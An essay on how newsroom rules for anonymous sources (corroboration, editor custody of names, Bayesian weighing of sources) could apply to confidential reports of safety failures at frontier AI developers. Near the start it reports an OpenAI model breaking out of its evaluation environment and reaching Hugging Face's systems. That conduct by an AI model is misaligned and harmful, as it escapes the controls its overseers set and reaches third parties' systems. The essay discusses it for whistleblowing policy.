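# Journalism's Rules for Anonymous Sources as a Model for Confidential Reports of AI Safety Failures

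## Anonymous sources in newspapers and confidential reports from AI companies

Newspapers, broadcasters and news agencies sometimes publish information from people they do not name. Editors allow this because some facts would otherwise never come out. An official who describes a secret programme, for example, may lose a job or go to prison. But readers cannot judge a source they cannot identify, so newsrooms use safeguards in place of the reader's own judgement. The two most important are that another source must support the unnamed person's claim and that a senior editor or lawyer must know who that person is.

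An employee who wants to report a danger inside an AI company is in much the same position as that official. Companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are called frontier developers. A safety failure at such a company is a dangerous event, a broken safety commitment or a concealed risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a recent failure in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Employees are often the first to see such risks. Whoever receives their reports has to judge how credible they are without exposing the employee.

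### Confidential sources and anonymous reports

The phrase "anonymous source" can refer to a confidential source or to someone who sends an anonymous report. The recipient of a report knows a confidential source's identity but withholds it from everyone else. Almost all the unnamed people in news stories are confidential sources. An anonymous report comes from someone whom even the recipient cannot identify, which is rare in journalism. *Everything-but-the-kitchen-sink*, Potter's guide for reporters, gives the example of the unmarked package containing parts of Donald Trump's tax returns that reached the *New York Times*.

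Confidential reports are easier to check than anonymous ones. CIRAS, a reporting service for the British railway industry, accepts only confidential reports because its analysts can ask the reporter follow-up questions and pass on the company's reply, which its *Confidential vs anonymous reporting* says they could not do with an anonymous author. Software has since weakened part of that argument. The hotline in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* both have an inbox through which staff can question a person they cannot identify. But staff still do not learn whether that person works on the team in question or has a grudge against it, and they cannot easily tell whether two anonymous reports come from two people or from one person writing twice.

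The second-source rule bars publishing an unnamed person's claim until another source supports it. The Associated Press says in *When is it OK to use anonymous sources?* that it routinely requires more than one independent source for such material. Sources are independent when they learned a fact separately, so that an error in one account does not carry into the other. Two engineers who each watched a model fail a test are independent, but if both heard about the failure from the same colleague, they have only one observation between them, however honest they are. The rule also offers some protection against sources' private motives, which is the reason the News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* gives for checking facts with several people.

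Under the custody rule, a reporter is not normally the only custodian of a source's name. A custodian is a person or body that knows the name and has promised to protect it. The Associated Press' *News Values and Principles* (2024) requires a manager to know the source's identity and keep it as confidential as the reporter does. At NPR, the American public radio network, only certain senior editors can approve an unnamed source. They first ask whether the person is genuine, is in a position to know and faces real harm, according to Ashford-Grooms's *Who said that?* (2025). Because reporters may have to share a name with an editor, the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* warns them not to promise that they will never share it. Bringing in an editor adds someone who did not find the story and may be harder to persuade, but who could also reveal the name.

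### Where an employee can take a concern

An employee of a frontier AI developer can take a confidential report of a safety failure to four places. They differ in who becomes the custodian and, more importantly, in what the recipient can find out.

The nearest recipient for a confidential report is the company itself, through a hotline or the board. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The company can examine its logs, repeat a test, question the staff who ran it and stop a release, which no outsider can do on their own authority. But it is also judging its own conduct. At OpenAI, the compliance team reviews a safety concern with experts and may send it to senior leadership or a board committee, but the company does not consider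 this review a formal investigation.

A government body can open an inquiry and seek penalties if the matter falls under a law it enforces. California's attorney general, for example, can sue for up to one million dollars per violation of SB 53, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). This condition is a serious limit. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the escape to Hugging Face and warned the government. They conclude that it is unclear whether American law would have protected that employee, since most state laws cover only reports of legal violations and SB 53 covers safety warnings only where the possible harm is catastrophic.

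An outside support organisation can advise the employee on law, security and dealing with the media, and can help them reach a lawyer, a regulator or a reporter, but it cannot make a company produce a document. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which assists insiders at AI companies, lists several such organisations in its *Contact Hub*. They include Whistleblower Aid, which represented the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, and The Signals Network, which also offers safe housing and financial help. AIWI's own consultation service, Third Opinion, lets an employee ask technical experts a question without disclosing anything confidential.

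A journalist can question other people, put the claim to the company and publish the result, but cannot compel anyone to answer. Talking to a journalist is also risky for the employee. OpenAI accepts that its staff are always free to report to outside authorities, yet it lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). It called on companies to set up a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. The signatories accepted that staff should use such a process first once it existed, but said staff should remain free to go to the public until then. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

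### The press as a channel

Much of what outsiders know about safety inside frontier developers has come through reporters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources to report on models the public had not seen. Some people still speak openly. In September, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported on a researcher who had just left Anthropic and gave a public warning.

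The fullest record of such disclosures is a collection that AIWI published in 2026. It contains 6 cases with publicly named whistleblowers and 16 in which journalists reported accounts from unnamed insiders between March 2025 and February 2026. In *Case Studies*, AIWI explains that it searched for all known whistleblowing at leading AI and technology companies, found more than 70 cases, and focused on those about AI safety risks or frontier developers. It tracked 30 selected cases involving unnamed insiders and judged 16 of them relevant to AI safety.

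The six named cases extend well beyond frontier developers. They involve Frances Haugen at Facebook, Timnit Gebru and Jack Poulson at Google, Shane Jones at Microsoft, Lukasz Krupski at Tesla, and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI with the other signatories of the 2024 letter. Of the sixteen unnamed cases listed in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic, though AIWI's own summary gives six for OpenAI and five for xAI. On either count, the unnamed cases are more concentrated, with OpenAI and xAI accounting for most of them. That could mean more failures at those companies, but it could equally mean that more staff are willing to talk or that more reporters have contacts there.

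Several entries show how differently a story can come to rest on unnamed people:

- In April 2025 eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing described a cut in safety evaluations from months to days. By AIWI's account METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, corroborated them.
- In August 2025 a single Meta employee was enough for a story about chatbot rules that permitted "sensual" conversations with children. The evidence was a 200-page internal document, and Meta confirmed that it was real.
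- In September 2025 more than 30 current and former xAI workers described requests for child sexual abuse material in conversations with Grok, the company's chatbot.
- In February 2026 one person familiar with the matter was the key source for a report that OpenAI had built a version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages and documents, to work out which employees could have leaked information.

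The Meta story did not need many witnesses because the company acknowledged the document behind it. The leak-hunting story had no such support in AIWI's summary, and it also shows the difficulties an unnamed employee faces.

The collection has limits as evidence. AIWI worked from public reports and did not ask any of the companies to corroborate them, so each case is only as strong as the original journalism. Not every entry is a safety failure. One concerns slow progress on Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, and another concerns subpoenas that OpenAI sent to nonprofit critics, a story that rested partly on named sources. Some of the insiders did not work for AI companies, such as the federal employees who were the sources for an entry about the use of Grok to monitor government staff. The consequences that AIWI lists may not have been caused by the reporting. French police raided xAI's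 offices days after a *Washington Post* story about Grok, but the timing does not establish that the story led to the raid. AIWI also has a position of its own. Karl Koch, who works there, argued against leaving AI companies to supervise themselves in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026).

Anonymity was much less common in a study of whistleblowers in other fields. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, randomly sampled 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Four of the 30 people (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. At least 17 people (57%) suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal. The share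 could be as high as 67%, because the sources are unclear about a few others.

The word "anonymous" covers two situations, and the four cases include both. Reporters at the *New York Times* knew who Thomas Tamm was and kept his name secret. The source of the Panama Papers, a vast leak of records about offshore companies, hid their identity even from the reporters.

Beri and Baker are right not to believe that the 13% figure holds for whistleblowers in general. They sampled from lists of well-known people, where someone nobody can name is unlikely to appear. Stories about named people also attract more coverage, so those cases become famous more easily. A tip that stays confidential throughout may leave no public trace. Beri and Baker add another explanation, that many whistleblowers were under severe stress and may not have thought clearly about protecting themselves.

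The retaliation figure is probably distorted in a similar way. An employer can punish only someone it believes it has identified, and a punished employee is more newsworthy than one who goes quietly back to work. The figure is therefore good evidence that named whistleblowers run a high risk, but much weaker evidence of the risk to people whose names a custodian has kept confidential.

By contrast, sixteen of AIWI's 22 cases involve unnamed insiders. But AIWI gathered those sixteen from a single year of press coverage, where unnamed sources are routine, and the six named cases from a much longer period. It also counted stories, some with dozens of sources, whereas Beri and Baker counted people. Neither source can establish the true share of AI employees who report without giving their names. Together, they do support the conclusion that insiders at frontier developers now use the press regularly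 and have good reason to fear being identified.

Reporters may be unable to check what these insiders tell them. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's example of a good source is someone who has read a company's board minutes and seen its bankruptcy filing. If that source is wrong, everyone will know within days, because a bankruptcy goes through a public court. A claim that a model deceived its testers, or that managers ignored a failed evaluation, may never be confirmed or disproved in public, because the proof is often in logs, models and test results that only the company can access. Hilton and colleagues complained in 2024 that AI companies had only weak obligations to share such information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Even if ten employees agree and an editor knows all their names, nobody outside the company may have seen the logs. It is unclear which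 parts of newspaper practice still work when the recipient of a report cannot see the evidence.

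## What the second-source rule requires and how it fails

The second-source rule is less strict on paper than its reputation suggests. The Associated Press, Reuters, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* all allow their editors to publish a claim from one unnamed person. Two of them treat this as a rare exception, one prefers a second source but doesn't require it, and one accepts first-hand knowledge in place of a second source. The rule is therefore mostly a custom, although a few newsrooms have written it down.

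### The written rules

The Associated Press policy dates from 2024, and Reuters' *Standards & Values* was online that year. The *Washington Post* policy is the version online in February 2020. The fullest public text of the *New York Times* policy is a staff memo from its executive editor, Dean Baquet, which Poynter (2016), a journalism training institute, printed in full.

| Organisation | Second source | When one source is enough | Who approves | First-hand knowledge |
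|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Required as a matter of routine | Rarely, when an authoritative figure gives very detailed information | A news manager | The source must be in a position to have it |
| Reuters | Normal practice | In exceptional cases, when a trusted source gives credible information | Editors, through a special authorisation procedure | Required of a single source |
| *Washington Post* | Preferred, and the two should be independent | When the source's reliability and the basis of the information justify it | The executive editor, managing editor and department head discuss it | Preferred |
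| *New York Times* | Ideal | When editors know that the source has first-hand knowledge | One of three top editors if the main news rests on unnamed people, otherwise a department head or deputy | Can take the place of corroboration |

The BBC's published policy emphasizes disclosure and approval. According to The Trust Project's *British Broadcasting Corporation*, a summary of the broadcaster's standards, the BBC must tell its audience what it can about an unnamed source without misleading them, especially when the source makes serious allegations. The BBC also gives its director of editorial policy a say over such stories. A story with only one source could meet these requirements.

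Some newsrooms do require two sources. PBS, the American public television network, generally asks its producers for at least two authoritative, independent sources. In 2017, the *Houston Chronicle* had what it called a "two-source rule", which required both sources to have the same first-hand knowledge. *A quick lesson on anonymous source usage* (Sullivan, 2017) describes an exception to that rule for what the newspaper's editor called a "golden source", such as a police chief discussing an investigation.

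These exceptions favour people in authority. A police chief or a cabinet secretary can suffice as the only source, because the office puts that person close to the facts and a false statement would have serious consequences. A junior engineer who watched a safety test fail may know more about that test than anyone in management, but is not an authoritative figure in the Associated Press's sense. An unnamed executive who denied the failure could more easily qualify as a single source than the engineer who saw it. The *New York Times* standard suits the engineer better because it depends on what a person witnessed, not on rank.

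The Associated Press exception also relies on detail as a sign of accuracy. Detail helps when a reporter can check some of it. A detailed account is harder to judge when nobody outside the company can look up its dates, names and test scores, because an honest source who is mistaken can be just as specific as one who is right.

Baquet wrote that requiring senior approval was partly meant to slow editors down, and he accepted that the paper would sometimes lose a story to a competitor. iMediaEthics' *New Anonymous Source Policy at New York Times to help protect 'Integrity'* reports that his deputy, Matt Purdy, compared stories that hinge on one fact from an unnamed source to improvised bombs. But an approving editor can only weigh what the reporter has gathered. In one well-known failure of corroboration in American journalism, the editors asked hard questions and still approved a false statement.

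### The Haldeman story

Journalists usually trace the two-source rule to the *Washington Post*'s coverage of Watergate. After the June 1972 break-in at the Democratic National Committee's offices in the Watergate complex, Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein spent months connecting the burglars to President Nixon's re-election campaign. This account of the rule's origin is more tradition than documented fact. Perry's *Watergate Case Study* describes reporters telephoning hundreds of people, and editors asking for another source when a story made them uneasy, but it does not describe a fixed rule of two.

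By October the reporters had established that five people controlled a secret campaign fund that paid for spying and sabotage against the Democrats. They believed one of the five was H. R. Haldeman, the White House chief of staff. On 25 October the *Post* reported that Hugh Sloan, the campaign's former treasurer, had named Haldeman in testimony to a grand jury, a panel that hears evidence in secret and decides whether to bring criminal charges.

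Sloan had given no such testimony. Yet the reporters thought they had four confirmations:

- Sloan spoke to them himself, but in hints. They took him to mean that Haldeman had controlled the fund and that he had told the grand jury so.
- An FBI agent confirmed the name, but called the man "John Haldeman". Haldeman went by Bob, and Nixon's other chief aide was John Ehrlichman. When Bernstein rang back, the agent told him that he could never remember first names.
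- Deep Throat, Woodward's secret source in the government, gave what Woodward took to be confirmation through a code.
- A lawyer in the Justice Department stayed on the telephone while Bernstein counted to ten.

Only the lawyer's confirmation failed outright. *All the President's Men* (Woodward and Bernstein, 1974) recounts that the managing editor, Howard Simons, asked for a fourth source after 7:30 p.m., when the story could wait only until 7:50. Bernstein called the lawyer, who would not confirm that Haldeman had controlled the fund. Bernstein then told him that the paper already had the story from three sources and knew that Sloan had told the grand jury. He said he would count to ten, and that the lawyer should hang up before he finished if there was any reason to hold the story. The lawyer stayed on the line, and Bernstein reported a fourth confirmation to his editors.

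The lawyer had meant to warn Bernstein off, but the reporters counted his warning as support. Woodward and Bernstein write that the lawyer had the instructions backwards. When their city editor, Barry Sussman, met the lawyer a year later, the lawyer blamed Bernstein for mixing up the signals.

Even without the mix-up, the signal would have been poor evidence. Bernstein had set up the call so that silence meant yes, so a lawyer who knew nothing about the testimony, or was too nervous to act, would also have appeared to confirm the story. He had also told the lawyer what three other people supposedly knew. Someone who has just heard that a matter is settled may hesitate to contradict it, so any agreement would have come partly from the other sources.

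The other three confirmations had a less obvious weakness. The story claimed both that Haldeman controlled the fund and that Sloan had told the grand jury about it. The reporters had evidence for the first claim and treated it as evidence for the second. They later admitted that they had never asked Sloan exactly what the grand jury asked him or how he replied, and that Bernstein's questions to the FBI agent had been perfunctory. When they reached Sloan on the evening after publication, he told them that Haldeman's name had never come up before the grand jury because nobody had asked him about it.

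The first claim appears to have been right. Deep Throat told Woodward that Haldeman had controlled the money, and Woodward and Bernstein understood Sloan to agree. Haldeman resigned in April 1973, and a grand jury indicted him the following March. But Deep Throat told Woodward that the mistake had set the investigation back by months. The White House, which until then had mostly avoided direct denials, now had a real error to attack. Sussman later listed two more errors in the article, one about an FBI interview with Haldeman that had not taken place and one about Haldeman's age.

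Additional editors probably would not have caught the problem. Ben Bradlee, the executive editor, had insisted on hearing exactly what the sources were asked and how they answered, three other editors had agreed to publish, and lawyers had read the copy. The editors needed an unambiguous answer from someone who knew what had happened in the grand jury room.

Someone who receives a report about an AI company is in a very similar position. The company's test logs are closed records, as the grand jury testimony was. Suppose an employee reports that managers knew a model had failed a safety test and released it anyway. Three colleagues may confirm that the model failed. But unless they also know what the managers saw, the more serious claim, the one about the managers, still has only one source.

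### Stories with one source, or none

In 2017, CNN published and then retracted a story about possible links between people in Donald Trump's administration and a Russian investment fund. The story relied on a single anonymous source, according to a journalism handbook from NYU, and two editors and a reporter had to resign. A retraction shows that a newsroom can no longer defend its evidence, but the source may not have lied and parts of the claim may still be true. A second source with separate knowledge would have given CNN a reason either to keep the story or to stop it before publication.

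In July 2015, the *New York Times* had several unnamed sources for its report that the Justice Department was opening a criminal investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails, but it still had to withdraw the claim. Baquet's stricter rules followed eight months later.

Corroboration also gives no protection if a reporter invents the corroborating sources, and only an editor who knows the sources' names can detect this. According to NYU's handbook, *New York Times* reporter Jayson Blair attributed parts of his 2003 coverage of the Washington sniper case to law enforcement sources who did not exist.

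### How much a second source adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why a second source is so valuable and how easily that value disappears. The figures here are only illustrative.

Take the claim that a company ignored a failed safety test. Let T mean that the claim is true and F that it is false. Before anyone has spoken to a source, the probability that it is true, written P(T), is 10%, so P(F) is 90%. Let S₁ mean that a first source asserts the claim. The vertical bar means "given that". A source asserts the claim 60% of the time if it is true, so P(S₁ | T) = 0.6, and 10% of the time if it is false, so P(S₁ | F) = 0.1. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the claim is true once the source has asserted it:

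P(T | S₁) = P(S₁ | T) × P(T) ÷ [P(S₁ | T) × P(T) + P(S₁ | F) × P(F)]

= (0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06 ÷ 0.15 = 40%

The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 claims of this kind, of which 100 are true and 900 are false. A source asserts 60 of the true claims and 90 of the false ones. Of those 150 claims, 60 are true, which is 40%. Having a source raises the probability that a claim is true from 10% to 40%, but the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

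Now let S₂ mean that a second source asserts the claim as well. If the two are independent, the second behaves just as the first did, whatever the first has told the reporter. The second source therefore asserts 60% of the 60 true claims, which leaves 36, and 10% of the 90 false ones, which leaves 9:

P(T | S₁, S₂) = (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.036 ÷ 0.045 = 80%

If the second source only repeats what the first told them, the probability stays at 40%. It would still be 40% with ten such sources, because they would repeat a false claim as readily as a true one.

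Reporters often cannot tell which kind of second source they have. Suppose there is an even chance that the second person is merely repeating the first. Once the first source has asserted a true claim, the second will do so with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8. For a false claim the figure is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55. The result is:

P(T | S₁, S₂) = (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.9) = 0.048 ÷ 0.0975 ≈ 49%

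This is well below 60%, the midpoint between 40% and 80%, because people who repeat a claim always agree with it, while independent sources often do not. Agreement therefore makes repetition more likely. In this example, it raises the probability that the second person was repeating the first from 50% to about 77%.

Two honest people who have never met can still make the same error. If two engineers read a result from the same faulty monitoring system, the fault will mislead both, even though each saw the result firsthand. Asking each source how they know is more useful than asking whether they have spoken to each other.

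The arithmetic also explains why editors make exceptions for some single sources. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a source is to assert a claim if it is true than if it is false. For the source in the example, the ratio is six to one. If a better-placed source would assert a false claim only 1% of the time, the ratio is sixty to one, and that person alone raises the probability from 10% to about 87%, which is more than two ordinary sources would. But it is hard to know in advance which sources are that reliable.

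The number of people a reporter asked matters too. Suppose the reporter asks ten independent people about a false claim. With the same figures, there is about a 26% chance that at least two will assert it. An editor who learns only that at least two of the ten did so should put the probability that the claim is true at about 30%, not 80%. A rule that counts only confirmations ignores the evidence from people who did not confirm. If one source asserts the claim and the second, asked separately, does not, the probability drops from 40% to about 23%.

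### Documents, traces and denials

The *Post*'s policy accepts that a relevant document can sometimes serve as the second source, and the paper's Watergate reporting contains a good example. In Miami, Bernstein persuaded an investigator to show him a $25,000 cheque with Kenneth Dahlberg's name on it that had gone into a burglar's bank account. Woodward found Dahlberg, who told him on the record that he raised money for Nixon and had passed the cheque to the campaign's treasurer or its finance chairman. The bank record and Dahlberg's account came from separate places, and neither relied on a promise of secrecy. Sussman considered this the most significant of the paper's Watergate stories.

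A reporter also has to check that a document is real and find out how its author learned what it contains. An employee's memo about a failed test adds little to the employee's spoken account, because both come from the same person. The memo can still show that the employee made the claim at the time and did not invent it after a dispute with the company. An automatic log is better evidence of the test itself, as long as nobody has altered it and the system that produced it worked.

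Physical and technical traces can be stronger still, since they do not depend on anyone's memory. Police found the notes "W.H." and "W. House" beside Howard Hunt's name in the burglars' address books. Woodward called the White House, where an operator tried to connect him to Hunt, and he later confirmed that Hunt was on the payroll. The address books connected Hunt to the burglars and the payroll connected him to the White House, but neither showed that anyone there had ordered the break-in.

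Another newspaper's story may not be a second source, because both papers could have spoken to the same person. The Associated Press therefore requires its staff to try to get another outlet's anonymous material on the record or, at a minimum, to confirm it through their own reporting. If they use it, they must attribute it to the outlet that first published it.

The company's own confirmation is usually the best evidence available to an outsider, because a company has little reason to admit to a damaging event that did not happen. Suppose it would confirm a true claim 20% of the time and a false one 1% of the time. If one ordinary source has already raised the probability that a claim is true to 40%, the company's confirmation would raise it to about 93%. Meta gave such a confirmation when it acknowledged its chatbot rules.

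A denial is much weaker evidence, since companies have reason to deny damaging claims whether or not they are true. If a company would deny 80% of true claims and 95% of false ones, its denial lowers the probability that a claim is true only from 40% to about 36%. If it would deny every claim, its denial leaves the probability at 40%.

That can change with how specific the denial is. The Watergate reporters had learned to expect what they called "non-denial denials", official statements that sounded like denials but did not contradict the facts in a story. On the evening before the Haldeman story appeared, a White House spokesman told Woodward that the reference to Haldeman was untrue and would not elaborate. Woodward and Bernstein thought this half-hearted, and added it to the story without changing anything else. The next day Sloan's lawyer denied specifically that Sloan had named Haldeman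 to the grand jury, the FBI or any other federal investigator. This denial was correct, the lawyer was in a position to make it, and others could have disproved it if it had been false. Haldeman (1972), in *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection*, noted with satisfaction that the White House had answered the story with a "good strong denial".

"No comment" generally means very little. An organisation that never discusses security matters will give the same answer whether a claim is true or false. The reply is more informative when someone answers one question and declines the next. Sloan's lawyer flatly denied the grand jury testimony, but would not comment when Woodward asked whether Haldeman had controlled the fund. He also told Woodward that he would not recommend an apology to Haldeman. Woodward could reasonably take this as a hint that the underlying claim was true, but not as confirmation,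 since a lawyer may have many reasons to stop talking.

Newsrooms have rules to keep a story's wording from hiding how many sources it has. The *Washington Post note on use of confidential sources* (2004) requires a reporter who writes "sources" to have more than one, and lets a reporter write that someone declined to comment only if that is true. Reuters also forbids the plural for a single source. The Associated Press does not let a story say that someone declined to comment while quoting that person anonymously, a practice that could lead readers to mistake one person for two.

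A reporter must also be free to look for the second source. The *Post* does not promise sources that it will refrain from further reporting or from trying to verify what they say. A recipient of safety reports who made that promise would give up the ability to corroborate them.

### How often newsrooms follow their rules

Most of the evidence on compliance concerns what readers can see in print. The best-known figures appear in *An Electrician from the Ukrainian Town of Lutsk* (Okrent, 2004). Daniel Okrent was the first public editor of the *New York Times*, a post the paper created for an in-house critic after the Blair scandal. Jason Williams, a journalism student, had read every bylined news story in the paper's main section for December 2003 for his master's thesis. He found that 40% of the stories used at least one anonymous source and that an average day's paper contained 36 such sources,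 more than half of them "officials" of some kind.

The paper introduced a stricter policy in early 2004, and Okrent commissioned Williams to repeat the count for April. Anonymous quotation had become slightly more common. Barely 2% of the stories with anonymous sources explained why the paper had agreed to withhold a name, and the paper meaningfully described only 8% of the unnamed sources. One month is a short time for a large newsroom to change its habits, but the paper was not giving readers the explanations its new policy called for.

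Neither count measures how many of the claims had a second source. Okrent saw a similar problem with the requirement that an editor know each source's name, because nobody outside the paper could check whether it was met. The paper's standards editor told him that internal spot checks had found a clear improvement, but readers could not verify this.

In a later study that did look at corroboration, students at Columbia University's journalism school compared six issues of the *New York Times* from just before the 2004 policy with six from autumn 2007. CJR's *About Those Anonymice* reports that average daily use of anonymous sources fell by half, and the share of anonymous citations that did not meet the policy fell from 87% to 79%. But uncorroborated anonymous sources rose by 7%. The policy had asked for corroboration particularly when an unnamed person made a damaging claim that was hard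 to verify, so the paper may have been cutting routine uses and keeping some of the riskier ones. Six issues from each period are too few to be sure. The students also worked from published stories, so they may have missed second sources that the articles didn't mention.

Other checks also found both progress and relapse. In two weeks of April, the *Washington Post* ran 66 staff-written stories with unnamed sources in 2004, 68 in 2005 and 45 in 2006, according to a column in Dawn. CJR's *NYT Internal Memo Addresses Anonymous Sourcing* (2010) reported that the *New York Times*' standards editor, Phil Corbett, told staff that year that the paper had used the stock phrase "not authorized" to speak nearly 300 times in a year to explain anonymity. In the same memo, published in Gawker's *New York Times Warns Newsroom on Anonymous Sources* (2010), he admitted that editors agreed they often strayed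 from their guidelines. iMediaEthics' *WaPo Bloggers Not Following Anonymous Sources Guidelines* reported that the *Post*'s ombudsman counted more than 20 unnamed sources without any explanation in two weeks of the paper's news blogs.

Baquet's 2016 rules seem to have had a quicker effect. According to VOA, Corbett reported that anonymous sourcing had fallen around 30% by that July. This is the paper's own figure for the first few months, and it again measures how often reporters used anonymous sources, not how well they checked them.

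It is easier for a newsroom to quote fewer unnamed sources than to find a second person who knows a secret. NPR (2025) attributes much of the continued reliance on anonymous sources in Washington to the difficulty of learning anything new about the federal government without them, especially since the Obama administration acted against leaks. When few people know a fact and all of them risk their jobs by discussing it, a reporter may follow every rule and still have only one source.

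## Who knows the source's name, and when the promise breaks

When only one person can vouch for a claim, much of a newsroom's confidence in it comes from knowing who that person is. The custody rule ensures that someone besides the reporter knows the source's name. But the source then has to trust each additional person who knows it, usually without having met them. Editors and owners were responsible for some of the best-known broken promises in journalism.

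### From the promise to the spot check

iMediaEthics' *Leaked memo from NY Times reminds staff of anonymous source policy* notes that the Society of Professional Journalists, an American professional body, advises reporters to question a source's motives before promising anonymity, to make the conditions clear and to keep their word. The conditions should cover who else will learn the name, how the story may describe the source and what the newsroom will do if a court demands the name. Otherwise, an employee who hears "this is confidential" may think the reporter would go to jail rather than reveal the name, when the reporter may mean only that it will not appear in print.

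Until 2004, a *New York Times* reporter working on a very sensitive story could promise a source that nobody else would learn their name. Allan Siegal, then the paper's standards editor, told WNYC Studios, a public radio producer, that a new policy had ended this by requiring an editor to know the identity of every anonymous source the paper quoted. Reporters therefore have to explain the rule before the source says anything.

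The editor then tries to find out whether the source is real, whether they are in a position to know, and whether they have a reason to mislead. The reporter can help show that the person is real by describing how they met and what proof of employment the reporter has seen. In the 2010 memo that Gawker published, Corbett listed useful questions about knowledge and motive, such as whether the source was at the meeting or has seen the document, and whether the company fired them. Corbett wanted reporters to share the answers with readers, but an editor needs them first. At a frontier developer, an engineer who ran a failed test is better placed to know what happened than a colleague who read about it in an internal chat, and either may own shares whose value the story could affect. Knowing a source's motive helps the editor decide which parts of the account need the most checking, though a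 motive does not make a claim false.

Editors who know a source's name do not always question the source's motive, and they can trust a senior official too readily. On the day the 2004 policy took effect, the *Times* ran a front-page account of the fall of Haiti's president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, that relied almost entirely on a "senior State Department official". Aristide disputed parts of it. Siegal defended the story because it was the only account available at the time, and said he did not think the official had any particular motivation, even though the American government's part in Aristide's departure was a central issue in the story.

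The 2016 memo that Poynter printed next requires a top editor's approval when a story depends on unnamed people for its main news. The department head must discuss the sourcing with the top editor in a conversation about that story alone, and must be ready to identify the source if asked. The top editor can therefore approve the story without learning the name, as long as at least one other editor knows it before publication.

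The memo also requires a note on each story naming the editor who approved the sourcing, and copy editors must not publish a story without one. The note does not name the source, so the paper can trace the decision without storing sources' names in its publishing system.

Finally, the standards editor can check whether people follow the procedure. Corbett wrote in 2010 that he did occasional spot checks to confirm that an editor knew each source's identity. These could catch a reporter who had told nobody, but they might not show whether an editor who knew the name had verified it. When the paper tightened its rules in 2016, its public editor, Margaret Sullivan, called the plan sensible but warned that the *Times* had often enforced its existing policy poorly, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cracks Down On Use of Anonymous Sources*.

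### What knowing the name can prevent

The *Washington Post* learned why editors should know a source's identity in 1980, when it published "Jimmy's World", Janet Cooke's story about an eight-year-old heroin addict. Cooke told her editors that a drug dealer had threatened her life, and they did not insist on knowing who the family was. City officials sent police to look for the boy, but they never found him, and the paper refused to identify him, citing its promise to protect its sources. A colleague who drove with Cooke through the neighbourhood where the boy supposedly lived later doubted that she knew it.

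The story won a Pulitzer Prize in April 1981. It was exposed as false within two days, because journalists at a newspaper where Cooke had once worked noticed that her official biography did not match what they knew of her education. When her editors questioned her, she admitted that she had invented Jimmy, and the *Post* returned the prize. There was no source, so the promise of confidentiality had protected only the reporter. Asking for a name might not have been enough, since Cooke could have made one up. An editor would have had to contact the mother or visit the home.

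The BBC's source was real. On 22 May 2003 David Kelly, a weapons expert at the British Ministry of Defence, met the BBC reporter Andrew Gilligan at a London hotel. They discussed the government's dossier on Iraq's weapons, which stated that Iraq could use some of them within 45 minutes of an order. A week later, in a live, unscripted radio interview, Gilligan said his source had told him that before publishing the dossier, the government probably knew the 45-minute claim was wrong. He later admitted to a public inquiry that this was his own conclusion and that he should not have attributed it to Kelly.

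Lord Hutton, the judge who led the inquiry, found the allegation unfounded in January 2004. He criticised the BBC for letting Gilligan broadcast it without an editor approving the script, and its managers and governors for failing to compare the broadcast properly with Gilligan's notes once the government complained. The BBC then asked Ronald Neil, its former director of news, to recommend changes. The Neil report, published that June, called for accurate notes made at the time, advised against breaking stories with serious allegations in live interviews, and set out an editor's right to know who an anonymous source was. In this case the notes mattered more than the name, because an editor who had confirmed that Kelly existed and knew about the dossier would still have missed the error without checking Gilligan's wording against what Kelly had said.

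Kelly also lost his anonymity. He told his managers in a letter that he had met Gilligan, and the ministry announced that an official had come forward. Its press officers then confirmed his name to reporters who guessed it. Gilligan, under heavy pressure over his story, emailed members of a parliamentary committee that was about to question Kelly and identified him as the source of another BBC journalist, Susan Watts. Kelly died within days of the hearing, and Hutton concluded that he had taken his own life. Gilligan later apologised to the inquiry for the email. He had become a danger to the source once his own reputation was at stake, and a second custodian would have needed to watch for that as well as for errors in the story.

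In January 2026 a supposed insider tried to fool several newsrooms at once. Someone claiming to be a software engineer at a food-delivery company wrote on Reddit that the company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and withheld well-paid orders from those who seemed to need money most. The post received 86,000 upvotes. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, writes in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* that he contacted the poster, who replied nine minutes later on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

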